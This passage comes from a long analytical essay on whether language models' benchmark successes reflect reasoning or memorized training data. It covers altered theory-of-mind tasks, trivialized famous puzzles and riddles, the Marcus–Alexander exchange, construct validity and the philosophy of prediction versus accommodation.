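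GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-old children. It solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. Smaller models and nearly all models from before late 2022 solved none.

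Kosinski replied to Ullman that eight alterations of two stories are anecdotes. He argued that a model's failure on some tasks doesn't prove that it would fail all others, and that no experiment can prove that an ability is absent. He also pointed out that failures can have irrelevant causes. Some poor children once failed an intelligence-test item because they didn't know the word "regatta", and GPT-3.5 might have failed on the transparent bag because it didn't understand transparency.

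The swan comparison rebuts the claim that a model never solves such tasks, but it doesn't answer Ullman's main point, which was about reliability. A capability has to be reliable, so failures on simple problems count against it, even though they can't disprove it. The results of Kosinski's own systematic test of GPT-3.5 supported Ullman's anecdotes, since most of the early success disappeared once controls were added. GPT-4's results are harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because one fixed template could not produce its pattern of answers.

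In 2025, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tested the suggestion about transparency in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. Their method, SCALPEL, adds one missing step at a time to a question that a model fails, to find the step that restores the right answer. They used 14 stories with transparent containers, ran each 20 times per wording, and asked which of two foods the character loves eating. GPT-4 scored 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually chose the food named on the label.

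Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone could see inside. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 40% when the story said that the character looked at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when it said that she looked and recognized what was inside. The extra sentence also moved the label further from the question and mentioned the character's thoughts, so Pi and colleagues tested whether either change explained the improvement. Accuracy was 27% when the character recognized what the label said and 56% when she visualized the contents. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even with the most helpful wording.

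These results weaken the case that the model was only copying a template, at least for GPT-4. A system that always answered that the character believes the label would have kept doing so even when she recognized the contents. GPT-4 seems to have often been able to work out what followed from her knowing the contents, but did not infer that she knew them. Its below-chance score also fits this explanation, because if she hasn't taken in the contents, she has only the label to go on.

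They don't fully vindicate GPT-4, however. Inferring what people know from what they can see is part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that is given this step has less to infer for itself. They conclude that GPT-4 did something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human theory of mind. GPT-4 had solved 90% of Kosinski's unexpected-contents tasks, which include controls where characters open the container or hear about its contents from a relative, but this did not predict how it would do when the container was merely transparent.

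In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) later looked for the same gap by testing GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on one problem in two settings. In the first, it predicted whether a character would take fruit from a nearby box or walk about 50 steps to a basket, across 243 combinations of what the character liked, what the character believed and what the containers held. In the second, the character chose between two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, with genres in place of fruits. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning in both settings, but its predictions in one setting correlated only 0.48 with those in the other. Muchovej and colleagues expected a correlation near 1 from anything with an abstract theory of mind. That may be too strict, because a long wait is a bigger nuisance than a short walk, so a good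 reasoner could treat them differently.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

From 2025 onwards, researchers applied Ullman's method to puzzles and riddles on a larger scale. Malek and colleagues, who altered 97 famous puzzles to make them trivial, also checked how much of each original solution appeared in the models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o used assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 76 of its 97 answers, and in 31 it gave nearly the whole original solution and got the answer wrong. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, the figures were 34 and 20.

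To test whether the models could do the easy reasoning at all, they also rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in new settings with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. Every model did better on these than on the trivial puzzles that looked like the famous ones. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and o1 from 50% to 59%. The resemblance to a known puzzle therefore caused some of the failures, and the models could do some reasoning that they had failed to show on the familiar wording. OpenAI's o3 showed no drop from the originals in this group (73%) to the trivial versions (75%), and it scored 80% on the versions in new settings.

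Models can fail easy problems for reasons other than copying a template. In the same study, models had to pick which of four assignments of true and false made a logical formula true. The formulas were randomly generated, so there was no famous answer to copy. Accuracy for o1 still fell from 100% on short formulas to 35% on the longest ones with the same number of variables, where guessing would score 25%. The likely causes are slips that accumulate over many steps and shortcuts that stop working, and these weaknesses in reasoning aren't evidence of prior exposure.

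Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, altered 25 well-known puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. The strongest models were almost perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 got 60% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. The obvious difference between the two is that o3 reasons at length before it answers, though it is also a newer model. Telling five smaller open models not to rely on memorized solutions or unstated assumptions raised their scores by 5 to 10 percentage points.

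Some of the marking is open to dispute. One variant has three ants on a triangle that "all randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the official answer is that they have no chance of colliding. Several models gave 3/4, the answer to the original puzzle. One wrote that it had read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which a person might also do with an apparent typing error. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also conclude that models do much worse than people on the variants, but give no scores for people.

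Failure on another of their variants is harder to excuse. A condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the original riddle, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose the lions, reasoning that three days without food would have killed or disabled them. The official answer is the room of fires, because the fires are safely in a fireplace. That answer is questionable, but this hardly matters here because the models' reasoning makes sense only for the original riddle.

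*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 30 riddles from the internet and on altered versions, each with a small change that removed the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, averaging 85% on the genuine riddles and 51% on the altered ones. A hundred adults, who each answered six items on paper with no time limit, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 51% on the genuine riddles and 81% on the altered ones.

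Fascendini and colleagues also measured memorization by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. For five of the nine models, the table shows how many of the 30 riddles the model completed almost verbatim, next to its accuracy.

| Model | Riddles completed almost verbatim | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
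| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |

Across the nine models, those that had memorized more riddles did better on the genuine ones. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. One would expect this pattern if models were recalling answers. It is some of the most direct evidence for the sceptics' view, and it suggests that exposure partly explains the high scores on the genuine riddles.

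Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it got 86% of the altered ones right, slightly more than the people did. So prior exposure to a riddle doesn't always lead a model to repeat the famous answer when the riddle has been changed.

Two things limit what these scores show about newer systems. According to Fascendini and colleagues, none of the models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of steps before answering, and models that reason at length did much better on altered puzzles in 2025. The newest models in the study also date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so Claude Opus 4.6's score of 35% does not measure how the leading models of late 2026 perform.

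### What the famous answer proves

A model that gives the famous answer to an altered puzzle has probably copied a template on that puzzle. Suppose a system that copies gives the famous answer 90% of the time, and one that works through the altered question gives it 10% of the time by misreading. The famous answer is then nine times as likely from copying, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of copying rises to 90%. The model's explanation can add further evidence, since a system that reasoned from what it knows about lions would almost never conclude that three days without food kills them.

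The 10% figure for misreading is the most open to question. In the riddle experiment, people looked for a trick in 12% of the altered items, but this may not support the 10% figure, because Fascendini and colleagues left out the eight trials in which the person already knew the riddle. Their participants mostly had no famous answer to fall back on, whereas the models had many.

People who have memorized an answer often fall back on it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Pi and colleagues note that people also did rather badly on the false-belief task with a transparent container in an earlier study. If people who knew the original puzzle gave its answer to the altered one 40% of the time, the ratio would fall from 9 to 2.25, and the probability of copying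 would fall from 90% to 69%. A fair comparison would test people who know the riddles by heart, preferably under time pressure if the model cannot write out its reasoning.

The inference from "it copied here" to "it never reasons" is much weaker, because a system may be able to reason and still not do so on a given occasion. A system that always copies would give the famous answer to an altered puzzle, but so would one that copies answers to famous puzzles and reasons about unfamiliar ones. Malek and colleagues' disguised puzzles distinguish between the two, and the models' better scores on them favour the second description.

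Fascendini and colleagues consider a different defence, that expecting a trick is rational when nearly every riddle in the training text has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this riddle did. The defence explains why the habit forms, but a model that relies on how a question looks will still go wrong when a new problem looks like an old one but has a different answer.

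Sceptics who count failures on altered versions against a model should also count passes in its favour. A model that only reproduced memorised answers would fail most altered versions, so a pass is strong evidence of ability, provided that the altered version hasn't leaked into the training data as well. Ullman declined to publish a systematic generator of alterations because developers could train on its output, and he remarked in a footnote that his own paper was probably spoiling the test for future researchers.

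### A low prior or a rule of proof

The sceptical starting assumption can mean two things. It may be a low prior probability that the model has the ability, which evidence can change. Or it may be a rule against crediting a model with an ability until certain conditions are met, however probable the ability is.

A sceptic with a low prior can dismiss a perfect score on a famous test and still be persuaded by three fresh questions. Suppose the sceptic gives a model a 5% chance of having the capability, and uses the earlier pass rates of 90% for a capable system and 10% for an incapable one. One pass on a fresh question raises the probability to 32%, a second to 81% and a third to 97%. If an old benchmark has an even chance of having leaked as a whole, no number of passes on it would raise the probability above 10%. Marcus and Davis are sceptics of this kind, since they say that a correct answer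 to a complicated example, definitely quite different from anything in the training set, would be an interesting success.

Ullman's main reason for setting a low prior is that people tend to see minds in things that have none. This tendency is a good reason to distrust someone's impression after a chat with a model, but a weaker reason to distrust a scored test on which the model must choose between "popcorn" and "chocolate", because it hardly affects the score. The prior should also reflect the record of similar systems. Applying a prior that was reasonable for GPT-3.5 in early 2023 to a 2026 model would ignore a good deal of evidence.

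If evaluators had to rule out prior exposure before counting a pass, almost no test of a commercial model would qualify, and they would have to discard evidence from tests the model probably hadn't seen. A more workable rule would require a test on which exposure wouldn't help. An evaluator could privately write altered versions of the test problems, decide in advance what would count as success, and use them only once. Landgrebe and Smith allow that benchmarks with tasks from after a model's training cutoff are a partial remedy.

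Ullman expects later models to pass the classic tasks and various alterations of them. He argues that even then it would be consistent to deny that the models have theory of mind while accepting the same tests as evidence of it in children, because people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. For example, it would be rude to ignore a person who says "Have a nice day", but the same words mean nothing when they come from a recording triggered by a sensor. Children have also had far less text to learn from than language models.

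The point about children is sound, since they are unlikely to have seen the test. But if no pattern of answers could count as evidence, even when the questions are new, the dispute is about whether "theory of mind" requires a particular internal process rather than about exposure. Ullman thinks silicon could in principle replicate any human mental ability, so a machine could meet even that standard, and he recommends combining language models with explicit models of how people reason about minds.

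Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines can never have general intelligence, because mathematics can't adequately model the complex systems that produce human intelligence. They don't claim that any single capability is impossible. In a Bayesian calculation, their claim about general intelligence amounts to a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Their warning about contaminated benchmarks doesn't depend on this argument. They also predict that models will fail on sequences absent from their training material. Unlike the claim of impossibility, this prediction can be tested with new questions.

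## The view that a pass still counts, and that a learned pattern can be an ability

Ana's position also has defenders, who don't have to share her guess that a leak was unlikely. Possible exposure makes a pass weaker evidence of ability but doesn't cancel it, though the remaining evidence may be very weak. The defenders also argue that learning from examples is an ordinary way to gain an ability, and that critics read too much into failures.

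### Learning a method from examples

Some critics argue that because a model learned to predict the next word in a text collection full of reasoning problems, prediction explains its right answers and nobody needs to credit it with reasoning. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that this works only if prediction and reasoning are competing explanations. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small logic problem, and a system could get better at such predictions by learning some logic. A model may not learn logic from its training text, but the training method doesn't rule it out. The training explanation also fits every possible output equally well, so it can't be used to predict which new questions a model will get wrong.

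Networks can learn a method this way. In a 2022 experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network memorized sums from its training data and also formed a general procedure for working sums out. On new sums, the memorized answers interfered with this procedure until a later phase of training removed them.

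Millière and Rathkopf distinguish memorization from competence much as Ullman did with multiplication. A network that has only memorized a table of sums is not competent at addition, but one that has learned a general procedure is, even if people add in some other way. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the tendency to treat any difference from the human method as a sign that the model's method isn't general. They accept human thinking as a place to start looking, but they don't think every competent system must share its features, even if it is the only clear example of thinking with language.

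People also learn to reason from examples. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested in 2022 that human logic grows out of pattern matching, with help from a culture that practises abstract thought. One of his examples comes from the psychologist Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the peasant replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. This is weaker evidence than Alexander needs, because the peasant may have followed the logic but refused to vouch for a stranger's premise. Still, the general point is hard to deny. A pupil who has practised a hundred quadratic equations and then solves a new one has learned a pattern, and teachers call that an ability.

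Nearly every model has trained on something similar to the test. If that alone disqualified a pass, it would disqualify most human passes too. The range of problems the learned pattern can solve matters more.

### Competence, performance and excuses

Failures are the usual evidence that a learned pattern applies only narrowly. Millière and Rathkopf think people interpret these failures too quickly. They distinguish performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, from competence, its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student might perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Researchers often consider that a language model may succeed without competence, but seldom that it may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf call this neglect auxiliary oversight.

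A test can understate a model's ability by demanding an extra skill. Hu and Frank tested whether models could tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. Models often did worse when a prompt asked them to pick the better sentence than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each. A comparison with people can also understate a model's ability if the people get more help. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as the people or better.

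A model may also need more computation to find the right answer. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ "were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few internal steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more steps, with nothing else changed.

Interference inside the model, as in the modular-addition network, is another possible cause. It is especially relevant to leaked tests because it means exposure to a test can hide an ability as well as create the appearance of one. Interference may be why models did better on altered famous puzzles once the characters and setting were changed too.

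A dispute about analogies shows why excuses like these need checking. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

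Counting is a different skill from seeing an analogy, so it is legitimate to blame the failures on counting. If that explanation is right, a model's scores should recover when it is given help with counting. If they stayed low, the failures would be evidence against the ability after all. Without a test like this, a defender could explain away any failure.

Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct test is to look inside the model, and they want mechanistic studies to accompany well-designed behavioural ones. They share the concern that a feature found inside a model may contribute little to what the model does. They treat both successes and failures as evidence that later findings can overturn.

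### What a failure on an altered question shows

Grzankowski and colleagues set out the critics' reasoning in three steps. First, a model that has an ability should succeed on any type of task for which that ability is enough. Second, the model fails one such task. Third, we should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its earlier successes. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this as a reasonable form of argument, but the last step holds only if nothing else explains the failure equally well.

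Models often make mistakes for reasons other than an inability to reason. They have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is closer to a problem of perception than one of thought. People make predictable mistakes too. They often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, but psychologists don't conclude from this that people can't reason about probability.

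Grzankowski and colleagues extend this defence to a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the man's son, saying "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even when the parent who died in the story was the mother. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the models jumped from the question to a familiar answer, much as people do with Moses and the ark.

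If this explanation is right, the model may reason well on other questions, but its correct answer to the original riddle is no evidence of reasoning. A model that says "the mother" whichever parent died probably jumped to that answer on the original riddle too.

They also ask how new a question must be to count as fresh. If only the names in a false-belief story are changed, the model may have more or less seen the question before. But it would be unreasonable to demand complete novelty, since familiarity with a task affects people's scores too. They admit that the answer is unclear, but say that critics who rely on failures should specify how much novelty they require.

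### Extrapolation from training data

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a position between the two camps in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They argue that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, and that the prompt directs them to the relevant patterns. Suppose a prompt gives "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20", then asks for 8 + 3. The most common continuation in ordinary text is surely 11, but a model will answer 12, because each example adds an extra one to the sum. The model has done more than repeat likely text, though it still depends on the ordinary addition it learned in training.

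On this account, models should do worse where the training data offers less to extrapolate from, and some results fit this prediction. Models can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, but do so less well when the tokens are rare in the training data. GPT-4 solved at most 35.6% of a set of planning problems about stacking coloured blocks, while people solved 78%. When the experimenters replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones but kept the structure, GPT-4's score fell to 2% or less.

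Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues recommend altered tasks to judge what a model can do, and standard tests to find out whether it will do a particular job. This is sensible advice, since a company that wants routine letters sorted can be satisfied with a model that has seen thousands of similar letters.

Their claim about limits has held up less well. In May 2025 they wrote that models could not apply their knowledge to a new set of items unless someone had already pointed out the relevant generalization. The strong scores of 2026 models on the rewritten river crossing, with its raft limit and its dove, are evidence against this. Supporters could call those successes longer extrapolations, but unless they state in advance how far extrapolation can go, any score fits their account.

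### Marcus, Alexander and fifteen questions

A public argument between Marcus and Alexander drew on several of these ideas. In January 2020, Marcus published a list of easy prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had failed, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient. GPT-2 added one trophy to two and got five, and it wrote that a speaker from the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. In August, Marcus and Davis (2020) published six failures by its successor, GPT-3, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, GPT-3 wrote that someone died after drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it.

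Those six came from a set of 157 tests, which Marcus and Davis (2020) listed in full in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. GPT-3 passed 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be difficult and had dropped those that a related system answered well, so they called the totals "essentially meaningless" as a measure of ability.

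Alexander ran nine of the GPT-2 prompts and the six GPT-3 prompts through a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counted five to seven of the nine answers as correct, depending on how strictly they were graded, and gave the model 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 prompts. He predicted that larger models would keep fixing such mistakes within a year or two.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus answered that the particular prompts mattered less than whether the general kinds of failure persisted. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many new failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to. Both men could therefore be right if GPT-4 passed every old question and failed many new ones.

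They disagreed more about how to read the 2022 scores. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) re-ran 80 of their examples on the newer version and found that it passed 50%, up from 45% in 2020. But it did worse on some examples. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly said seven in 2020 but said five in 2022. Alexander had retested only old failures, so he could not have detected this kind of decline.

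The selection matters because GPT-3's answers were partly random. In 2020, it had passed two of the six prompts at one setting and failed them at another. If an unchanged model got each such prompt right half the time, it would get at least four out of six right 34% of the time. A model that had improved to 80% on each prompt would do so 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a real improvement is only about 2.6. The ratio would be higher if an unchanged model got these prompts right less than half the time.

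Alexander also blamed some failures on the prompts. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which is a natural continuation because people from New Jersey wouldn't usually mention that they speak fluent English. A clearer prompt produced the answer that a person from Trenton most likely has English as a first language. Marcus and Davis had already objected to this defence in 2020, on the grounds that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Alexander has the better case on the Trenton example, because the original prompt didn't make clear what it was testing. But if an examiner often has to search for the right wording, the model isn't reliable, and reliability is part of having a capability.

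In 2023, a post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 had answered all fifteen questions correctly. Luck is a poor explanation, since a model with an even chance on each question would get all fifteen right about once in 33,000 attempts. The remaining alternative to ability was that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training. Marcus and Davis had already warned in Communications of the ACM that published examples often end up in training data, and a commenter on the post suspected that OpenAI had included these deliberately.

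Another commenter replied that the published posts contained GPT-3's wrong answers but no correct ones, so a model that copied them would have failed. If so, exposure would have made GPT-4 less likely to succeed without the ability. But some correct answers had been published. The 2020 article gave two ways to get a dining table through a doorway, tipping it on its side or taking its legs off, and the intended ending to a story about a boy who already has a top. Alexander's own post included many correct answers from the newer GPT-3, which could have helped if they reached GPT-4's training data.

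The third piece of evidence came from a commenter who informally reworded "a couple of" the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well on them. GPT-4 also didn't seem able to reproduce Marcus's actual prompts when asked. The commenter didn't give the new wording, so it is hard to know how much the questions differed from the originals.

The effect on the likelihood ratio depends mainly on the chance that GPT-4 had absorbed the right answers. If we ignore luck and assume for simplicity that a model that had absorbed them would pass all fifteen as often as a capable one, the ratio for the fifteen passes is 1 divided by that chance. If a capable model passes each reworded question 90% of the time and one relying on absorbed answers passes 60% of the time, two passes multiply the ratio by 2.25. The chances in the table are illustrative.

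| View of what was online | Chance that GPT-4 had absorbed the right answers | Ratio for fifteen passes | Ratio with two reworded passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions were online, so it knew the answers | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Only wrong answers were online | 0.2 | 5 | 11 |
| Right and wrong answers were both online | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

On the last view, which fits the published texts best, someone who first saw a 50% chance that GPT-4 could reliably answer everyday questions of this sort should have raised it to 82%, or to 67% without the reworded questions. Those two checks, though quick and poorly documented, were therefore slightly stronger evidence than the whole original list. Better information about the training data would also have helped. Marcus complained after GPT-4's release that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the training data, so nobody could explain the model's successes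 or predict its failures.

### How far does the pattern reach?

Sceptics reasonably object that if any learned pattern counts as an ability, then a table of memorized sums is an ability to do those sums, and a model that can recite one riddle has the ability to solve it. Every pass would then prove an ability, which would make the word meaningless. The psychologist Steven Pinker, responding to Alexander, doubted that each larger model would avoid the last one's mistakes. Even if it did, he wrote, this would not show that human language works like GPT, or that the models were approaching general intelligence.

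Defenders can answer by stating which problems the pattern covers, in what wording, and how often the system solves them. For example, they could claim that a model solves 90% of river-crossing puzzles with up to five passengers and any list of pairs that can't be left together, in any ordinary wording. A model that had only memorized the classic answer would soon fail on these puzzles, so the claim can be tested whether one calls what the model learned a pattern or an ability.

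An examiner can also use a stated range to decide what to test. If the examiner draws ten fresh crossings at random from that range and counts eight or more correct answers as a pass, a model that meets the claim passes 93% of the time. A model whose pattern gives it only an even chance of solving each crossing passes about 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 17.

Both sides have to agree on the range before the test. Otherwise a defender can narrow it after each failure and a critic can widen it after each success. Marcus lists physical, social and practical reasoning but sets no difficulty or pass rate, so one new blunder in any of them can seem to confirm his case. Alexander came closer to a checkable claim in his second post. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 someone would produce a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and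 suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard.

Some disagreement will remain even with a well-chosen range. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that theories differ over which features of a human mental state are essential to it and which merely accompany it in people. An examiner who, like Ben, thinks reasoning takes more than right answers could accept that a model solves nine in ten crossings without calling that reasoning.

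## The view that what a pass shows depends on how the system was built

Suppose two language models each solve nine of the ten river-crossing puzzles in a published set. One developer trained its model on thousands of such puzzles, and the other made no effort to train for them. On a third view, the first model's score is weaker evidence of reasoning ability, because that model had more ways to score nine without being able to reason.

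In *Measuring the Ruler*, a 2026 ICML paper, Schmon argues that a benchmark supports a claim about a system's capability only when someone has validated the benchmark for that system. Systems have different optimisation histories, meaning what their developers trained them on and which results they tried to improve. A benchmark can therefore be good evidence about one system and poor evidence about another.

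Schmon's examples are GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). The leading models have scored close to the maximum on all three for some time. Researchers call this saturation. The Evaluating Evaluations Coalition (2026), a research group, found it in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. The usual response is to write a harder test, but Schmon also treats saturation as evidence about the link between the score and the capability.

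GSM8K shows how that link could weaken. When its makers published it in 2021, no model could have trained on its questions. Developers then spent years trying to raise their scores on it, while copies and imitations of the questions spread across the web. A high score in 2026 therefore came about differently from one in 2021. But near-perfect scores alone don't prove that the link has weakened, since models that had simply become good at school maths would also achieve them.

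Schmon proposes that benchmark papers include a short "Validity Transfer Report" stating the relevant assumptions. A useful report for GSM8K would state which models the benchmark's makers had checked it on, what those models had trained on, and what kind of later training would make the check out of date. However, only the developer of a commercial model can say whether such training took place. Validating every benchmark again for every new model would also take a lot of work, so evaluators would probably have to do it for groups of models with similar training.

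### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to validate their tests because they can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly and must infer it from answers to a questionnaire. They call the trait a construct, and a test has construct validity if its results reflect the construct it is meant to measure.

A test can give very consistent results without construct validity. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a coding benchmark that ranks models almost identically every time. Its makers took the questions from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones that trained on that site. Adding more questions from the site would make the scores more precise but no more valid. Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* points out that consistency is enough for ranking methods. A claim about capability, however, needs validity.

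*The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes a four-step check that is standard in educational testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for each condition, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence falls short. For example, the conclusion that a model can solve new school-level word problems depends partly on its GSM8K score not coming from recall. If the developer keeps the training data secret and nobody has tested the model on new questions, there is no evidence for that condition, and researchers can conclude only that the model answers GSM8K questions correctly.

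In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis released in 2026, Kearns (2025) tried to quantify this. Kearns starts from the hope that the flaws of single benchmarks will average out across many that claim to measure the same ability. Psychologists typically use latent factor models to look for a few hidden traits that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. With language models, the main trait found this way mostly reflects size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything. Computer scientists have methods that account for size, but these ignore measurement error and so count the quirks of particular benchmarks as ability.

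Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores, with some error. Kearns fitted the model to results from a public leaderboard, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the computer scientists' method did.

Averaging scores across benchmarks reduces errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, such as a few wrong answers in a key. It doesn't remove the effect of exposure, because a developer whose training data contains one popular benchmark probably has others in there too, and exposure pushes scores upwards on all of them. A statistical model that uses only sizes and scores can't separate widespread exposure from real ability. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, address unequal exposure by giving every model the same training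 on a benchmark before testing it, though this measures what a model can do after that training.

### Theories built to fit the evidence

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about the similar question of whether evidence supports a theory less if a scientist used it to build the theory. They say a theory "accommodates" evidence its author built it to fit, and "predicts" evidence its author didn't use.

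Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. In Copernicus's system this follows from the basic layout, because the Earth periodically passes other planets as they all orbit the sun. Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, needed extra circles whose sizes and speeds astronomers adjusted to match what they saw. Both systems fit the backward motion, but most people feel it supports Copernicus more.

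The most extreme explanation is that a theory gets no support from evidence used to build it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such evidence had no chance of refuting the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives a counterexample from Colin Howson. An urn holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a large number of tickets, replacing each one, and finds that 30% are black. The natural hypothesis is that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws suggested this hypothesis, and they also support it very well.

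John Worrall's position is more moderate. Many theories have a general core and some adjustable numbers that scientists have to set from observations. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but an experimenter can work it out from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. On Worrall's account, the bands support that wavelength only for someone who already has reason to think light is a wave, and they don't support the wave theory itself. If the theory, with that wavelength filled in, then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, this success supports the whole theory. The single-slit pattern is use-novel, meaning nobody used it to build the theory.

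Use-novel evidence can be old. Astronomers knew about a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but he didn't use it to construct general relativity, so it counts fully as evidence for the theory. Worrall says the main trouble with the creationist account of fossils is that creationists needed the facts to construct it, not that the facts were already known.

Other philosophers think that only background knowledge and the logical relation between theory and evidence matter. Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". People who propose a theory before they have the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and Keynes attributed prediction's apparent advantage to that reason. Howson agreed. Finnur Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodation, or fitting a theory to existing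 data, even has an advantage, because such data are less likely to be the product of manipulation. Old benchmarks have a similar merit, since nobody could have tailored them to a model that didn't exist yet.

Alan Musgrave raised a related objection. If two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, and only one used the evidence, then the evidence would support the theory for one and not for the other. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, agrees that this would be absurd, but replies that his account is a logical one, because support depends on whether the theory needed the evidence to fix its details, regardless of how a particular scientist arrived at it.

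A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why the way someone arrived at their answers can still be informative. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The lists are identical, but almost anyone would trust the second person more about the hundredth toss, because anybody can copy out a list, while a guesser would have only a 1 in 2^99 chance of getting 99 tosses right. Marc Lange added that if the tosses had strictly alternated between tails and heads, people would trust both forecasts about equally, because someone who had only watched would also see the pattern.

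### A curve through every point

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) explains the advantage of prediction in terms of overfitting, which means matching the available data so closely that the result does badly on new data.

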